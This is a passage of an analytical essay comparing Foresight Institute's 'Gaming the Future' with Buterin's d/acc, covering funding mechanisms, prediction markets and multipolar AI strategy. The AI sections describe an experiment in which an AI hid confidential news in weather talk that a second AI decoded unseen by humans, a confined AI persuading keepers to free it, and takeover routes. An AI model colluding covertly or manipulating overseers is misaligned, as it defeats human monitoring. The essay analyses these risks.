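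Miller and Drexler hoped this process would lead to Paretotopia, a future that depends on the gains being large. Suppose two countries each have an income of 10, and one could seize 2 from the other. If peace and new technology would raise both incomes to 100, an attacker would risk a gain of 90 to win 2. This gives people who see it more reason to work on increasing total income rather than argue over how to divide it.

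However, the Pareto test does not depend on how the gains are divided. If one country's income rose to 189 and the other's to 11, the change would still pass. Many changes that most people would want also fail the test. Closing a coal mine might clean the air for a million people, but it fails if a single miner loses out and isn't compensated.

### Harm to people outside the deal

A voluntary deal can harm bystanders more than it benefits the people who make it. Say a factory sells paint to a builder and dumps the waste in a river. The factory gains $50 from the sale and the builder gains $30, but a fisherman downstream loses $200 worth of fish, so the three together are $120 worse off.

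Foresight Institute's *Improve Cooperation*, the fifth chapter of the first edition, covers this kind of problem in discussing where one person's property ends and another's begins. Physics doesn't settle this, because almost everything a person does affects others slightly. In the chapter's example, somebody builds a sphere around the Sun that never crosses your orbit but blocks all your sunlight. The authors expect people to invent new kinds of rights for such problems, as happened with pollution credits and radio frequencies.

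In the river example, the fisherman could own a right to clean water. The factory would then have to pay him at least $200 for his consent, and the sale would not go ahead because it is worth only $80 to the other two. But if a thousand people fish in the river, the factory would have to bargain with all of them, and one person holding out for more money could block even a worthwhile project. The chapter discusses this problem using the example of radio, where a broadcaster would need permission from the owner of every plot of land the signal crosses.

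The case for applying this to outer space is too optimistic because it overlooks people who arrive later and find the best asteroids taken. The argument is that a public registry of claims there would leave everyone at least as well off as before, since nobody owns these resources yet.

They are more cautious about internet companies. A person opens a Gmail account voluntarily, but Google can later close it without explaining why, and she loses everything that depended on it. They call this "a very poor form of cooperation" and want known rules and easier ways to leave, so they too consider consent at sign-up insufficient.

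### Quadratic funding

A public good is something people can benefit from whether or not they pay, and one person's use of it doesn't leave less for others. Examples include flood barriers, free software and the network security that Breitman described. Ordinary deals provide too few public goods because each person can hope that someone else will pay.

Quadratic funding is one way to get more money to public goods. Buterin, the economist Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in their 2018 paper "Liberal Radicalism". According to King's summary of Weyl's talk, a project should receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions.

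- If 100 people give $1 each, every square root is 1, they add up to 100, and the project receives 100², or $10,000.
- If one person gives $100, the square root is 10, and the project receives 10², or $100.

The donors gave $100 in both cases. The first project gets another $9,900 from a matching fund because a hundred people wanted it. The second gets no match because a person who is the only one to value something can buy it themselves. The match also gives small donors a reason to give. When 99 people have already given $1 each, the next dollar raises the project's total by $199, from $9,801 to $10,000.

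No real fund could pay such sums for long, so a platform must scale matches down to fit its budget. Buterin's *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective* reports $175,000 in matching funds for 695 projects, an average of about $250 each. The formula still affected who got the money. In the fifth round, according to HackerNoon, the security researcher Samczsun received $4,631 in contributions and a match of $15,704, more than three dollars for every dollar donated. The trading service 1inch.exchange received $58,566, mostly from a single contribution, and a match of only $7,893, about 13 cents per dollar.

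The formula depends on knowing who is a separate person. Someone who secretly gives $1 from each of 100 accounts turns $100 into $10,000, just as 100 real donors would. Projects can also pay people to donate. A participant in a Foresight seminar pointed out that Gitcoin projects offering kickbacks, or hinting at free tokens later, attracted far more support than others.

Quadratic funding is also not always voluntary, because someone has to supply the matching funds. Donors do so by choice on Gitcoin, but Weyl suggested to the seminar that taxes could pay for the match. He also presented a scheme in which owners name a price for their property and must sell to anyone who offers it. That scheme goes against the book's guiding principle, because an owner must sell her house at that price even if she would rather keep it.

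### Dominant assurance contracts

Alex Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract, which he published in 1998 and explained to the same seminar group in 2021, needs no outside money. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of that session, recounts his example of a town that will flood unless its residents pile up sandbags. Some residents stay home because they expect others to do the work, and some because they fear that nobody else will come and they would drown beside a half-built wall.

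An ordinary assurance contract deals with the second worry. People pledge money on condition that enough others do, and get it back if the total falls short. Kickstarter works this way, but most of its projects fail. Tabarrok's version adds a bonus for those who pledged to a project that missed its target.

Suppose ten neighbors want street lights. Each would value them at $150, and the organizer needs all ten to pledge $100 each. If the plan fails, he promises to pay $5 to everyone who pledged. One neighbor, Ann, has to decide whether to pledge.

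| | The other nine all pledge | At least one of the others refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pledges | She gains $50 | She gets her money back and $5 |
| Ann refuses | She gains nothing | She gains nothing |

Pledging is better for her whatever the others do, which makes it what game theorists call a dominant strategy. If the lights cost the organizer $950 to install, he earns $50 when the plan succeeds and pays out at most $45 when it fails.

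If there are twelve neighbors and he needs only ten, someone who is sure that ten others will pledge does better to stay out and enjoy the lights for free. But the plan should still succeed in theory, because as long as it is on course to fail, anyone who has not pledged can gain by joining.

Tabarrok tested this in laboratory experiments with real money. Bonuses raised the share of successful projects by about 20 percentage points, and paying them only to early contributors worked best. In theory the organizer never has to pay a bonus, but in the experiments organizers paid one about a third of the time. The contracts might work less well with busy people, since the players were already in the laboratory and pledging took no extra time or effort. Tabarrok hoped to run a field experiment with a crowdfunding company.

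When someone asked about bad projects that get funded because people want the bonus, Tabarrok conceded the point and said it needed study. A neighbor who does not care about the lights might pledge only to collect the $5 bonus, then have to pay $100 when the plan unexpectedly succeeds. Because he agreed to the contract, this result would be fair under the book's principle. But someone who never pledged has no say in the contract, even if the lights shine into their bedroom.

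The session also bears on who influenced whom, because it shows Foresight's group learning about Buterin's work more than two years before *My techno-optimism*. The session's summary names a paper he wrote with Hitzig and Weyl as another approach to the problem. It recommends Tabarrok's contracts when people already know which public good they want, and quadratic funding when they still have to find out.

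### Robin Hanson's betting markets

Buterin got the idea of prediction markets from Foresight's circle. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means that traders together consider the event about 30 percent likely. Anyone with better information can make money by trading, which makes the price more accurate.

Robin Hanson wanted scientists to use prediction markets to settle disputes. In *Could Gambling Save Science* (1990), he complained that universities reward people for being popular with insiders rather than for being right. If geologists had been able to bet on continental drift in 1915, those who called Alfred Wegener's theory impossible would have had to risk money against it or let its odds rise.

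Hanson also saw the markets as a way to fund research, which is a public good when its results are published. In one of his examples, a foundation wants to know whether the neutrino, a subatomic particle, has a mass above a certain value. It puts money into a betting market on the question and lets others choose the method.

1. A laboratory spends $300,000 on a careful measurement and keeps the result secret.
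2. The market puts the chance of a high mass at 4 percent, but the measurement puts it at 0.1 percent at most.
3. The laboratory bets against a high mass, then publishes its evidence.
4. As other traders are convinced, the odds fall to 0.7 percent. The laboratory sells its bets for a profit of $400,000, enough to cover the research.

Hanson signed this paper as a visiting researcher at the Foresight Institute. In the acknowledgments, he says the ideas grew out of talks with friends connected with Xanadu, a company that was building an early rival to the World Wide Web. He describes Drexler, Miller and the entrepreneur Phil Salin as "particularly influential". He also thanks Chris Hibbert, who spoke to Foresight's group about prediction markets three decades later.

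Hanson tried the idea at Xanadu. In *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market*, he recalls that 18 employees and consultants bet on whether cold fusion would work, using a paper trading system on the common room wall. By May 1990 the price had fallen to 7 percent. They then bet on whether Xanadu would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. The price started around 70 percent, but Deng died first. A former employee explained that the active traders could follow the programming but knew little about the parent company, which later withdrew its support. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* says Hanson's market was probably the first inside a company.

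Marc Stiegler, another of the 2021 seminar speakers, was the manager who supported it. Foresight ran its own market at its 1999 annual gathering, and people mailed checks to its office to take part. One of the claims was that world economic output would double between 2025 and 2030.

Hanson might have thought of betting on science without his friends Miller and Drexler, though he says they influenced him. The economist Edward Leamer independently published a similar proposal in 1986, and Hanson notes in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal* that he found it only some years after making his own.

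### Futarchy and Ethereum

By 2000 Hanson had extended the idea to government in a scheme he called futarchy, in which people vote on values and bet on policies. He later presented it to Foresight's seminar.

*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) illustrates futarchy with a hypothetical proposal to bail out the banks. The country has chosen national income in ten years as its measure of success, and traders bet on that income in two markets, one for a future with the bailout and one for a future without it. Each token pays $1 for every trillion dollars of income. If tokens average $24.94 in the bailout market and $26.20 in the other, traders expect national income to be $1.26 trillion higher without the bailout, so the government rejects it. The bailout market then cancels its trades and returns the money, while the other market pays out ten years later based on actual national income.

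A rich bank could try to buy the result it wants by pushing up the price of the bailout tokens. In his essay, Buterin recommends a video of Hanson debating this with the blogger Curtis Yarvin, who wrote as Mencius Moldbug. David Friedman joins in later. Hanson and Friedman argue that other traders could profit by selling the overpriced tokens. The bank would have to keep outspending all of them for as long as the market ran.

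That debate took place at Foresight Institute's 2010 conference. The institute announced that a video of Hanson and Moldbug debating futarchy there was online, and *Foresight 2010* (Peter, 2010), an attendee's blog post from January 19, says the conference was held the previous weekend. Buterin almost certainly meant this recording, since the speakers and subject match. He had therefore learned from a Foresight event nine years before he wrote *My techno-optimism*, though the event predated the Intelligent Cooperation program.

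Buterin also contacted Hanson in 2014 with questions about futarchy, according to Hanson's account in CoinDesk's *The Father of Futarchy Has an Idea to Reshape DAO Governance* (2016). Hanson later became an adviser to Augur, a prediction market built on Ethereum.

Buterin concluded that futarchy would suit large decisions better than small ones. He imagined an analyst who expects a company's shares to be worth $7.20 in a year, give or take $2.50, and thinks the chief executive adds 8 cents to the price. If traders value that contribution at 30 cents, the analyst should bet against the executive, but the small gain from being right could easily disappear in the much larger swings of the share price.

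He also worried about badly chosen goals. If a country chose average income, the market could favor a policy that killed everyone except the very rich. He thought it safer to start with decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), groups that manage shared money through smart contracts. A DAO could use futarchy only to decide who received its new tokens, and the worst outcome would be wasted tokens.

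Martin Köppelmann's company Gnosis tried to put this into practice. In April 2016, he and Matt Liston, a co-founder of Augur, received $15,000 from the Ethereum Foundation for three experiments, two of which tested whether people with a reason to manipulate a market could do so. The next month, Gnosis proposed a futarchy for The DAO, which then held more than $150 million. Köppelmann spoke to Foresight's group about prediction markets five years later, so he too had begun his work outside the group.

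### Negative contributions on Gitcoin

All these mechanisms let people pay for something they want, but Buterin also tried letting them pay to stop something they didn't want. After Gitcoin's fourth round, in early 2020, he argued in *Negative votes in quadratic funding* that negative contributions were a natural extension of the formula. He started from quadratic voting, where a person can cast several votes for or against a candidate but pays the square of the number of votes, so three votes cost nine times as much as one.

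In the simplest version, the square root of each payment against a project is subtracted from the sum. If 100 people give $1 to a project and 20 people pay $1 to oppose it, the sum is 80, and the project receives $6,400 instead of $10,000. The opponents spend $20 to remove $3,600. A single opponent would remove $199, the same amount the hundredth supporter added.

The symmetry is mathematically fair, but people did not experience it that way. Gitcoin tried negative voting in its fifth round that spring and recorded that it "didn't fare well". The payouts show little about its effects. Antiprosynthesis, a combative Twitter personality, received $13,813 in the fourth round and $5,350 in the fifth, but a critic's YouTube channel more than doubled its income over the same period.

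Buterin's claim in *My techno-optimism* that decentralized groups respond badly to harm came from this episode. One failed experiment is weak support for such a general lesson, and a different design might have gone better. But the difficulty is familiar. A donor only has to decide what she likes, while someone who penalizes a project has to justify the loss to people who worked on it and may retaliate in the next round.

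Under the Pareto test, a negative contribution is objectionable because the project loses money without agreeing to it. But a system that accepts only positive contributions has the same fault as the sale of paint, because it can harm people who haven't agreed to the transaction. For example, a hundred people could voluntarily fund a website that publishes the home addresses of twenty others, who would have no way to object.

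*Gaming the Future* would deal with this by giving people rights that others cannot take without their consent, and by building defenses against those who try. Buterin is less confident that a decentralized group can agree on who has wronged whom. Both rely on defense to make cooperation safe, a conclusion the book draws from a theory of consent. Buterin reached it independently, more than a year before the first edition appeared, and he himself traces it to watching a Gitcoin funding round go badly.

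### Who brought the ideas

The dates make it possible to compare the two sides for each invention.

| Mechanism | Inventor | In Foresight's circle by | Around Ethereum by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets for scientific claims | Leamer (1986) and Hanson, separately | 1990 | 2014 |
| Futarchy | Hanson, 2000 | 2010 | 2014 |
| Quadratic funding | Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018 | 2021 | 2018 |
| Dominant assurance contracts | Tabarrok, 1998 | 2021 | No clear date |

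Weyl and Tabarrok presented finished inventions at the 2021 seminars. Audrey Tang presented methods that Taiwan's government was already using, including quadratic voting in the Presidential Hackathon, a national competition. The first edition of *Gaming the Future* refers readers to Tang's seminar and describes Ethereum as the first system with "a sound smart contract architecture". Foresight was learning about these subjects from Ethereum's developers and their allies. Buterin's own work is part of the reason the book and his essay both sound enthusiastic about new ways to fund public goods.

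Hanson also came to the seminars with a finished idea, but he had worked on it at Foresight thirty years earlier, with help from two of the people most closely involved in its later thinking. His link to Buterin is well documented. Buterin credited Hanson by name, wrote to him, and recommended a debate that Foresight had hosted. Prediction markets, one of the tools for info defense in *My techno-optimism*, therefore came to Buterin from Foresight's circle. They came through Foresight's activities in 1990 and 2010, so he would have had them even if the Intelligent Cooperation program had never started.

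## Many AI systems or one dominant system

Buterin and Foresight's Peterson, Miller and Duettmann all oppose handing superintelligent AI to a single company, government or world body. The three Foresight writers have argued since 2017 that many AI systems can keep one another in check, much as people and institutions do now. Buterin likes the idea but doubts that such a balance would last, so he has looked for other ways to keep people in charge.

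### A civilization that is already intelligent

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, starts from the claim that civilization as a whole is already a superintelligence. They presented the paper at a UCLA colloquium on catastrophic risk, according to Foresight Institute.

They borrow a thought experiment that Miller and Drexler published in 1988, in which someone passes problems and rewards through a window into a sealed box. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy but do little else. A box with a person in it can solve many more problems, and a box with an industrial civilization in it can solve vastly more. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems that others set, the civilization is the most intelligent of the three.

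This superintelligence consists of people, companies and programs that make requests of one another. It has no overall goal and nobody steers it, but because most of them can refuse requests, it drifts in Pareto-preferred directions, which make some participants better off and none worse off. Peterson and colleagues therefore want AI developers to strengthen this process rather than design a replacement. Machines might eventually do most of the thinking, but they would do it for many owners with different aims.

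The authors' later book qualifies the claim that civilization serves human interests. It mentions the atrocities people commit against animals and attributes them to the lack of any voluntary arrangement between species. Civilization has been very good for those who can bargain, but often terrible for others. People would keep their place in it only while they had something to offer or could safely refuse a deal.

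### Building one AI or many

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished a slow takeoff, in which AI improves gradually in many places, from a fast one, in which a single system suddenly pulls ahead and takes control. Although they favor decentralization, Peterson and colleagues agreed with Bostrom that a fast takeoff is both more likely and more dangerous.

Bostrom wanted developers to give the first such AI the right goal, because an AI told only to make paperclips might turn the solar system into paperclips. Peterson and her co-authors objected that philosophers have argued for thousands of years about what is good, and that the technology will probably arrive before they agree. They compared the search for the perfect goal to the search for a perfect dictator. In their view, political philosophy made progress when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking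 whether there had to be a single ruler.

Their alternative starts from Bostrom's assumption that developers can control the first superintelligent AI well enough to choose its goal. If so, developers can also prevent it from seizing power. They could then release many such systems at once, to different owners with different purposes.

This is a good argument against trying to build a benevolent ruler. It does not help if the developers turn out to have no control, and it does not explain why developers who do have control would share it. A company two months ahead of its rivals would have to give up its lead when that lead is worth most. Separate ownership also does not guarantee that systems behave independently, since a thousand copies of one system might all have the same flaw.

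Peterson and colleagues cited OpenAI as a hopeful example because its founders had promised to distribute AI widely. They quoted Sam Altman's prediction that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. Buterin used the same company as a warning in his 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He recalled that OpenAI's founders had wanted to keep Google from controlling the future of AI, and that years later the company was no longer open in any usual sense.

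Peterson and her co-authors also use the US Constitution as a model. Its designers were trying to avoid tyranny rather than create the best possible government, so they divided power among institutions that would obstruct one another. Peterson and her co-authors recommend the same approach to AI, accepting some delay and inefficiency in return for a lower risk of disaster. They concede that the American founders had an easier job because they could draw on long experience of human nature. The founders also had the advantage that courts and legislatures cannot make themselves far more capable within a month.

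### Security against a smarter attacker

AI systems can check one another only if they can't break into one another's computers. Peterson and colleagues rely on proofs like seL4's to prevent such break-ins, because these proofs hold however intelligent the attacker is.

Bostrom had warned that a confined superintelligence might still persuade its keepers to release it. The paper says such gullibility does not seem plausible. This is the weakest step in its argument, because criminals persuade people to give away passwords every day, and an AI with many keepers would need to convince only one of them.

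The paper also shows that Foresight's Peterson, Miller and Duettmann were following Ethereum closely by 2017. They saw it as a way around secretly corrupted chips, but estimated that computing on Ethereum cost at least ten thousand times as much as using a special tamper-resistant chip, which they considered too expensive for anyone to adopt. They also cited Buterin's 2016 account of the rescue of The DAO's investors and called the rescue "a terrible precedent". They were therefore reading Buterin more than six years before he published *My techno-optimism*, which is evidence that Ethereum's ideas were reaching Foresight.

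### AI systems as new players

Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, the ninth chapter of *Gaming the Future*, repeats much of the 2017 paper and describes another danger, which could arise before anyone has built a dominant AI. If a government believes that a rival will soon have an AI capable of taking over the world, it has a reason to attack first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The belief does not have to be true, so a race for sole control could start a war even if sole control is impossible.

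The authors want countries and companies to compete over useful services, which can benefit everyone, rather than over weapons, where both sides spend resources and at most one wins. This distinction is hard to maintain when an AI that finds software flaws can help people repair or exploit them.

They describe six ways to keep an AI agent's decisions in line with the wishes of the person giving it a task. The person can choose the agent carefully, inspect how it works, limit what it can access, explain the task well, reward cooperation and monitor the results. Each method covers gaps in the others. An AI bookkeeper, for example, needs access to the accounts, so access limits cannot stop it from falsifying them, but an audit might.

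Cryptography could help small participants keep up with large ones. In an example from the AI researcher Andrew Trask, Alice has an AI model and Bob has data that would improve it. Alice sends Bob an encrypted copy of the model, which he can train on his data but cannot read, and Alice decrypts the result. She can then do the same with Carol. Nobody has to hand over a model or data to a central company. Such methods are currently too expensive for large-scale use.

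They also discuss research by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggesting that AI agents could cooperate where people usually fail to, if each agent could examine the other's code and prove what it would do. For instance, two companies could let their agents exchange valuable work because each company could verify that the other's agent would deliver.

The same ability could defeat the checks. In an experiment, De Witt and colleagues gave an AI bad news about Microsoft that it was supposed to keep secret, but allowed it to talk about the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it wrote about clouds on the horizon. Human readers missed the meaning, but a second AI understood it and changed its investment advice. Having many AI systems offers much less protection if they can conspire in front of the people watching them. The authors acknowledge the problem and expect people to develop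 better safeguards gradually.

An early reader doubted that this would be enough. *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, a July 2022 blog post, called the book very optimistic about AI systems being cooperative and about reproducing the Constitution's checks and balances among them.

*ITERATE THE GAME*, Foresight Institute's final chapter, warns that the balance could fail. If one participant grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is, people can no longer count on everyone to deal voluntarily. The chapter gives this danger as the reason for acting now. It says such decisions would normally be better left to future generations, but a race to claim the resources of space could end with one winner and leave those generations no decisions to make. It proposes setting up arrangements so beneficial that later, more powerful participants would rather keep them than risk overthrowing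 them.

### Buterin's fear of control and doubts about balance

Opponents of a single global AI project favor many competing AIs, a plan Buterin calls "polytheistic AI". He shares their fear of central control. He told 80,000 Hours that instead of breaking up a protest, Russian police can let it proceed, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at night days or months later. A world government with superintelligent AI could do this to everyone, and people would have nowhere to escape to.

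Buterin also presented the case for a single project. If there were only one superintelligent AI, people would know what to switch off in an emergency, and countries would not be racing to build theirs first. Under a milder proposal, an AI would perform one act that makes the world easier to defend and then shut down. Buterin's main objection is that people do not trust anyone enough to let them run such a project.

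He said that by any ordinary political theory, many AIs are clearly better than one. His doubts come partly from running Ethereum. People take part in the network with programs called clients, and a flaw in a client that most of them use could disrupt the whole network. One client, Prysm, once had a share of more than 70 percent, which fell below 45 percent only because community members worked to reduce it. If people who value decentralization have to work this hard to preserve it, companies that want to win probably won't preserve it by accident.

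### How a small lead can grow

Buterin's strongest argument concerns the speed of growth. He made it to 80,000 Hours in words, but two simple equations make it precise.

Suppose one AI starts with a capability of 2 and another with 1. Let x be an AI's capability, t the time, and k a number that sets the pace. If each AI improves in proportion to its capability, then

dx/dt = kx

This is exponential growth. Both AIs double in the same amount of time, so the stronger one always stays exactly twice as capable.

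But a better AI may also be better at the work of improving AI. If doubling its capability makes it improve four times as fast, then

dx/dt = kx²

An AI that starts at x₀ then reaches x₀ / (1 − x₀kt), which gives the following results.

| kt | Stronger AI | Weaker AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.67 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |

At kt = 0.5, the formula gives the stronger AI infinite capability, while the weaker one has reached 2, the stronger one's starting level. In practice, shortages of chips, electricity or experimental data would slow the leader at some point, but by then it might already be too far ahead for anyone to stop.

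Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump in the stronger AI's lead. If that AI discovered how to get a hundred times as much out of its computers, a 2-to-1 lead would become 200-to-1 almost at once, and the AI could use its advantage to make the next discovery first.

A multipolar strategy therefore needs more than several roughly equal AIs at the start. Under the second equation, any small difference between them grows. Checks and balances would have to keep working while the participants' relative strength changed faster than institutions usually change.

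### How defenders of many AIs could answer

They could dispute the equation. Easy improvements tend to come first, and if later ones are hard enough to find, a lead shrinks. With dx/dt = k√x, for example, the ratio falls from 2 to about 1.46 by kt = 2. Nobody can settle by argument alone which equation is most accurate, and the answer may change as AI systems take over more of the research.

The answer closest to *Gaming the Future* is that the AIs would trade. The book predicts that AI systems will sell specialized services, so each could use what the others are good at. Suppose two AIs start with capabilities of 2 and 1, and each improves at a rate equal to a constant k times its own capability times their combined capability. When kt reaches 0.2, where t is time, the stronger one is at 5 and the weaker one at 2.5, compared with 3.33 and 1.25 if they work alone. Both gain from trading,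 and the stronger one stays twice as capable as the weaker one.

Both AIs gain from this arrangement, so it is Pareto-preferred, but the stronger one gives up the chance to widen its relative lead. An owner who wants more medicine or money would choose to trade, while an owner who wants to dominate would prefer 3.33 against 1.25 without trade to 5 against 2.5 with it. The case for many AIs therefore depends on keeping domination unattractive or unachievable.

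Many weaker AIs could help with that. If the leader starts at 2 and has twenty rivals that start at 1, the rivals together are stronger until kt reaches about 0.47, which is about 95 percent of the way to the point where the leader's growth becomes explosive. But they would have to notice the danger and act together before then, and waiting for clear proof might use up most of that time.

An AI could also lead in capability and still lack the power to conquer. If the world's important computers were provably secure, an AI six times as capable as its rivals would still fail to break into them. This is the most useful answer because it does not depend on the leader being generous or growth being slow. Buterin would probably agree with it, since much of d/acc consists of such defenses. In *d/acc*, his January 2025 sequel, he argues that an AI trying to take over would have to hack computers,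 release a plague or manipulate people, and that d/acc already includes a defense against each.

### What would be left for people to do

Buterin objects even to a stable balance among superintelligent AIs because he thinks it would leave people as pets. Foresight's work also raised this concern, but treated it mainly as an economic problem.

Peterson and colleagues expected human skills to lose nearly all their economic value once machines could do everything better, so people would need capital to have anything to trade. They revived a proposal from *Engines of Creation* called Inheritance Day, on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the resources of space. No one owns these resources yet, so nobody would have to give anything up. Most of each share would stay in a trust and reach its owner gradually, so that inexperienced owners could not lose everything through early mistakes.

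*WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* relies partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The principle is sound, but it does not guarantee that people can earn a living. Suppose an AI can produce 1,000 reports or 100 designs in an hour, while a person can produce one of either. The person should make designs, because the AI gives up ten reports for each design it makes, while the person gives up only one. But if an hour of the AI's time costs a dollar, it can make a design for one cent, so the person can charge at most one cent for an hour's work. Inheritance Day is a better answer to this problem, if the AIs respect human property.

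Buterin wants people to become more capable themselves. For now he recommends AI tools that involve people at every step, such as drawing programs in which an artist and an AI keep revising the same picture. Brain-computer interfaces could later make communication between people and AI much faster, and people might eventually upload their minds. The resulting superintelligence would be partly human. He wants an open-source movement to lead this work so that people's thoughts aren't read by a company's secret software.

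Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, thought this was a false hope. He said dangerous AI might arrive in five or ten years, well before good brain-computer interfaces. He also argued that the human part would only slow the machine down, like a live bird built into a fast aircraft, and that competing companies and armies would soon remove it.

Buterin replied that intelligence, unlike flight, is not easy to define. Human intelligence evolved largely to deal with other people, and today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and video, so people may still have something to contribute. He conceded that competition might eventually push people out anyway. The concession is serious because he rejects polytheistic AI on the grounds that competition would upset it. A partnership between people and machines faces the same pressure unless something holds back AI systems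 that operate without people.

The two sides are closer on this subject than their overall strategies suggest. Foresight Institute's chapter also raises the possibility of "human-AI symbiotes" and recommends strengthening people's position over weakening the machines. Foresight offered the book online as a living text, so this passage doesn't reliably show who had the idea first, and science fiction writers had imagined such mergers long before either side.

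*ITERATE THE GAME* and Buterin also both draw on Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which imagines an economy of uploaded human minds that copy themselves until most earn barely enough to keep running. *ITERATE THE GAME* argues that this is less alarming than it sounds, because minds living at subsistence need not suffer, and if the most efficient workers turn out to have no experiences, there is nobody to suffer. Buterin, by contrast, fears a future in which competition favors minds that are less and less conscious. He told 80,000 Hours that in such a world he might board a spacecraft and leave at 99 percent of the speed of light.

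### Liability and a pause button

After Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, people concerned with AI safety told him that the defenses he proposed would take decades to build, while superintelligence might be six years away. He considered this the most compelling criticism of the essay and responded in *d/acc* with two proposals for slowing dangerous AI.

He starts with legal liability, which would let people harmed by an AI sue those responsible. He would first hold users liable, because they decide what an AI is for. That would encourage developers to build what he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", machines that respond to a person's intentions, and discourage AIs that might act on their own. Some users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that develop AI and offer it as a service.

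His most original suggestion is to hold people liable if an AI hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a disaster. Suppose a company can save $1 million by skipping a security upgrade, at a 1 percent risk that an AI will use its machines to do $500 million of damage to others. Skipping the upgrade is profitable unless the company is liable and rich enough to pay the damages, in which case it faces an expected cost of $5 million.

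Buterin's proposal addresses companies' weak incentive to adopt secure software, a problem Peterson and colleagues described in 2017. They hoped constant theft would strengthen that incentive, while Buterin would use the courts to create similar pressure before attacks happen.

If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. It would work as follows:

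1. Manufacturers put a trusted chip in large-scale AI hardware, but not in consumer devices.
2. Each week, the hardware needs signatures from three major international bodies to keep running. At least one of the three must have no military ties.
3. The same signatures work for every machine, so the bodies cannot approve one country's computers and shut down another's.
4. If one body refuses to sign, all the hardware stops.

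The third point matters because Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from the rules.

In the growth example, cutting k to a tenth would make growth take ten times as long, but the stronger AI would still be six times ahead when it reached a capability of 10. A pause would therefore give people time to build defenses but would not restore the balance between the AIs. Buterin calls a pause a temporary stopgap, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what requires a supercomputer today.

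The proposal would also require a decentralist to accept a lot of central control. Any one of the three bodies could threaten to shut down the world's data centers to get something it wanted. Buterin would limit this power by making selective shutdowns impossible and exempting personal computers.

Peterson and colleagues at Foresight had also accepted strong enforcement, but to stop attacks. Their active shield would be a network of mutually suspicious watchers with "an effective monopoly of force", which rival powers would have to switch on at the same moment. They admitted having no simple answer if one side finished first and decided to strike. Neither AI chapter of the book proposes a way to halt AI development.

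### A possible route through Drexler

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin mentions the Open Agency Architecture, which divides an AI system into separate parts with human feedback between them. If Foresight's thinking on AI reached him, it was most likely through this architecture.

Drexler had been recommending something similar for years. Peterson and colleagues cited his 2015 proposal to use advanced AI only in restricted forms, each for a particular kind of problem, until researchers know how to make a general one safe. *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS* quotes his vision of AI as a growing collection of services. If Dalrymple took the idea of an open agency from Drexler, this part of Buterin's essay draws indirectly on the work of one of Foresight's founders. The dates do not establish that Dalrymple did so, since he used the name before Drexler published his own model. Even if he did, the idea would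 have come from Drexler's own research on AI, and Buterin could have found it without the Intelligent Cooperation program.

### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the remedy

Buterin was still defending his position in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), posted on April 9. He debated Guillaume Verdon, who runs the computing company Extropic and helped start effective accelerationism under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. They discussed whether anyone can or should steer AI progress and who benefits from open-source AI. The episode summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes d/acc as a call to accelerate more carefully to avoid both concentrated power and a loss of control, which were also Buterin's two main worries about AI in 2023.

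Foresight's authors share both worries, and Duettmann warned again in October 2024 that a winner-takes-all arms race could decide civilization's future. But their main remedy is the balance among many AIs that Buterin considers unstable. Their strategy gives little or no space to his own remedies, which are closer ties between people and machines and a way to stop most of the world's AI hardware.

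This disagreement is evidence that Buterin did not simply take his position from the book, because it concerns the central question of what should happen when superintelligence arrives. He may still have read the book, since people often argue with what they read. But his essay describes polytheistic AI as a general position in the debate, tests it against his experience with Ethereum, and does not discuss the book's particular answers, such as comparative advantage or agents that verify each other's code. The best explanation for the shared opposition to a single ruler is that the two sides reached it independently. Foresight's authors came to it through Miller's work on markets and secure software, and Buterin through thinking about authoritarian governments and the difficulty of keeping Ethereum decentralized.

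## Cryptocurrency money for AI safety and strategy

Blockchain donors have given hundreds of millions of dollars to organizations that work on AI safety, pandemics and similar risks. This money brought together many people from Buterin's and Foresight's circles, but recipients rarely adopted their donors' strategies. Buterin's largest gift to AI safety went to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit whose current approach he thinks could have authoritarian results. There is more evidence that the giving influenced Buterin himself, who learned about pandemic defense from projects he funded.

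| From | To | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | GiveWell, which recommends charities | 2021 | $50 million | Charity |
| Buterin | CryptoRelief | May 2021 | About $1.2 billion at face value | Covid relief in India, later also Balvi |
| Buterin | FLI | 2021 | $670 million when recorded, roughly $500 million to $550 million when sold | No conditions |
| Buterin | Research on secure hardware and systems | By March 2026 | About $40 million | Privacy and cybersecurity |
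| Protocol Labs | Its Network Goods team | Early 2020s | Up to about $7 million a year | New ways to fund public goods |

### The Shiba Inu coins

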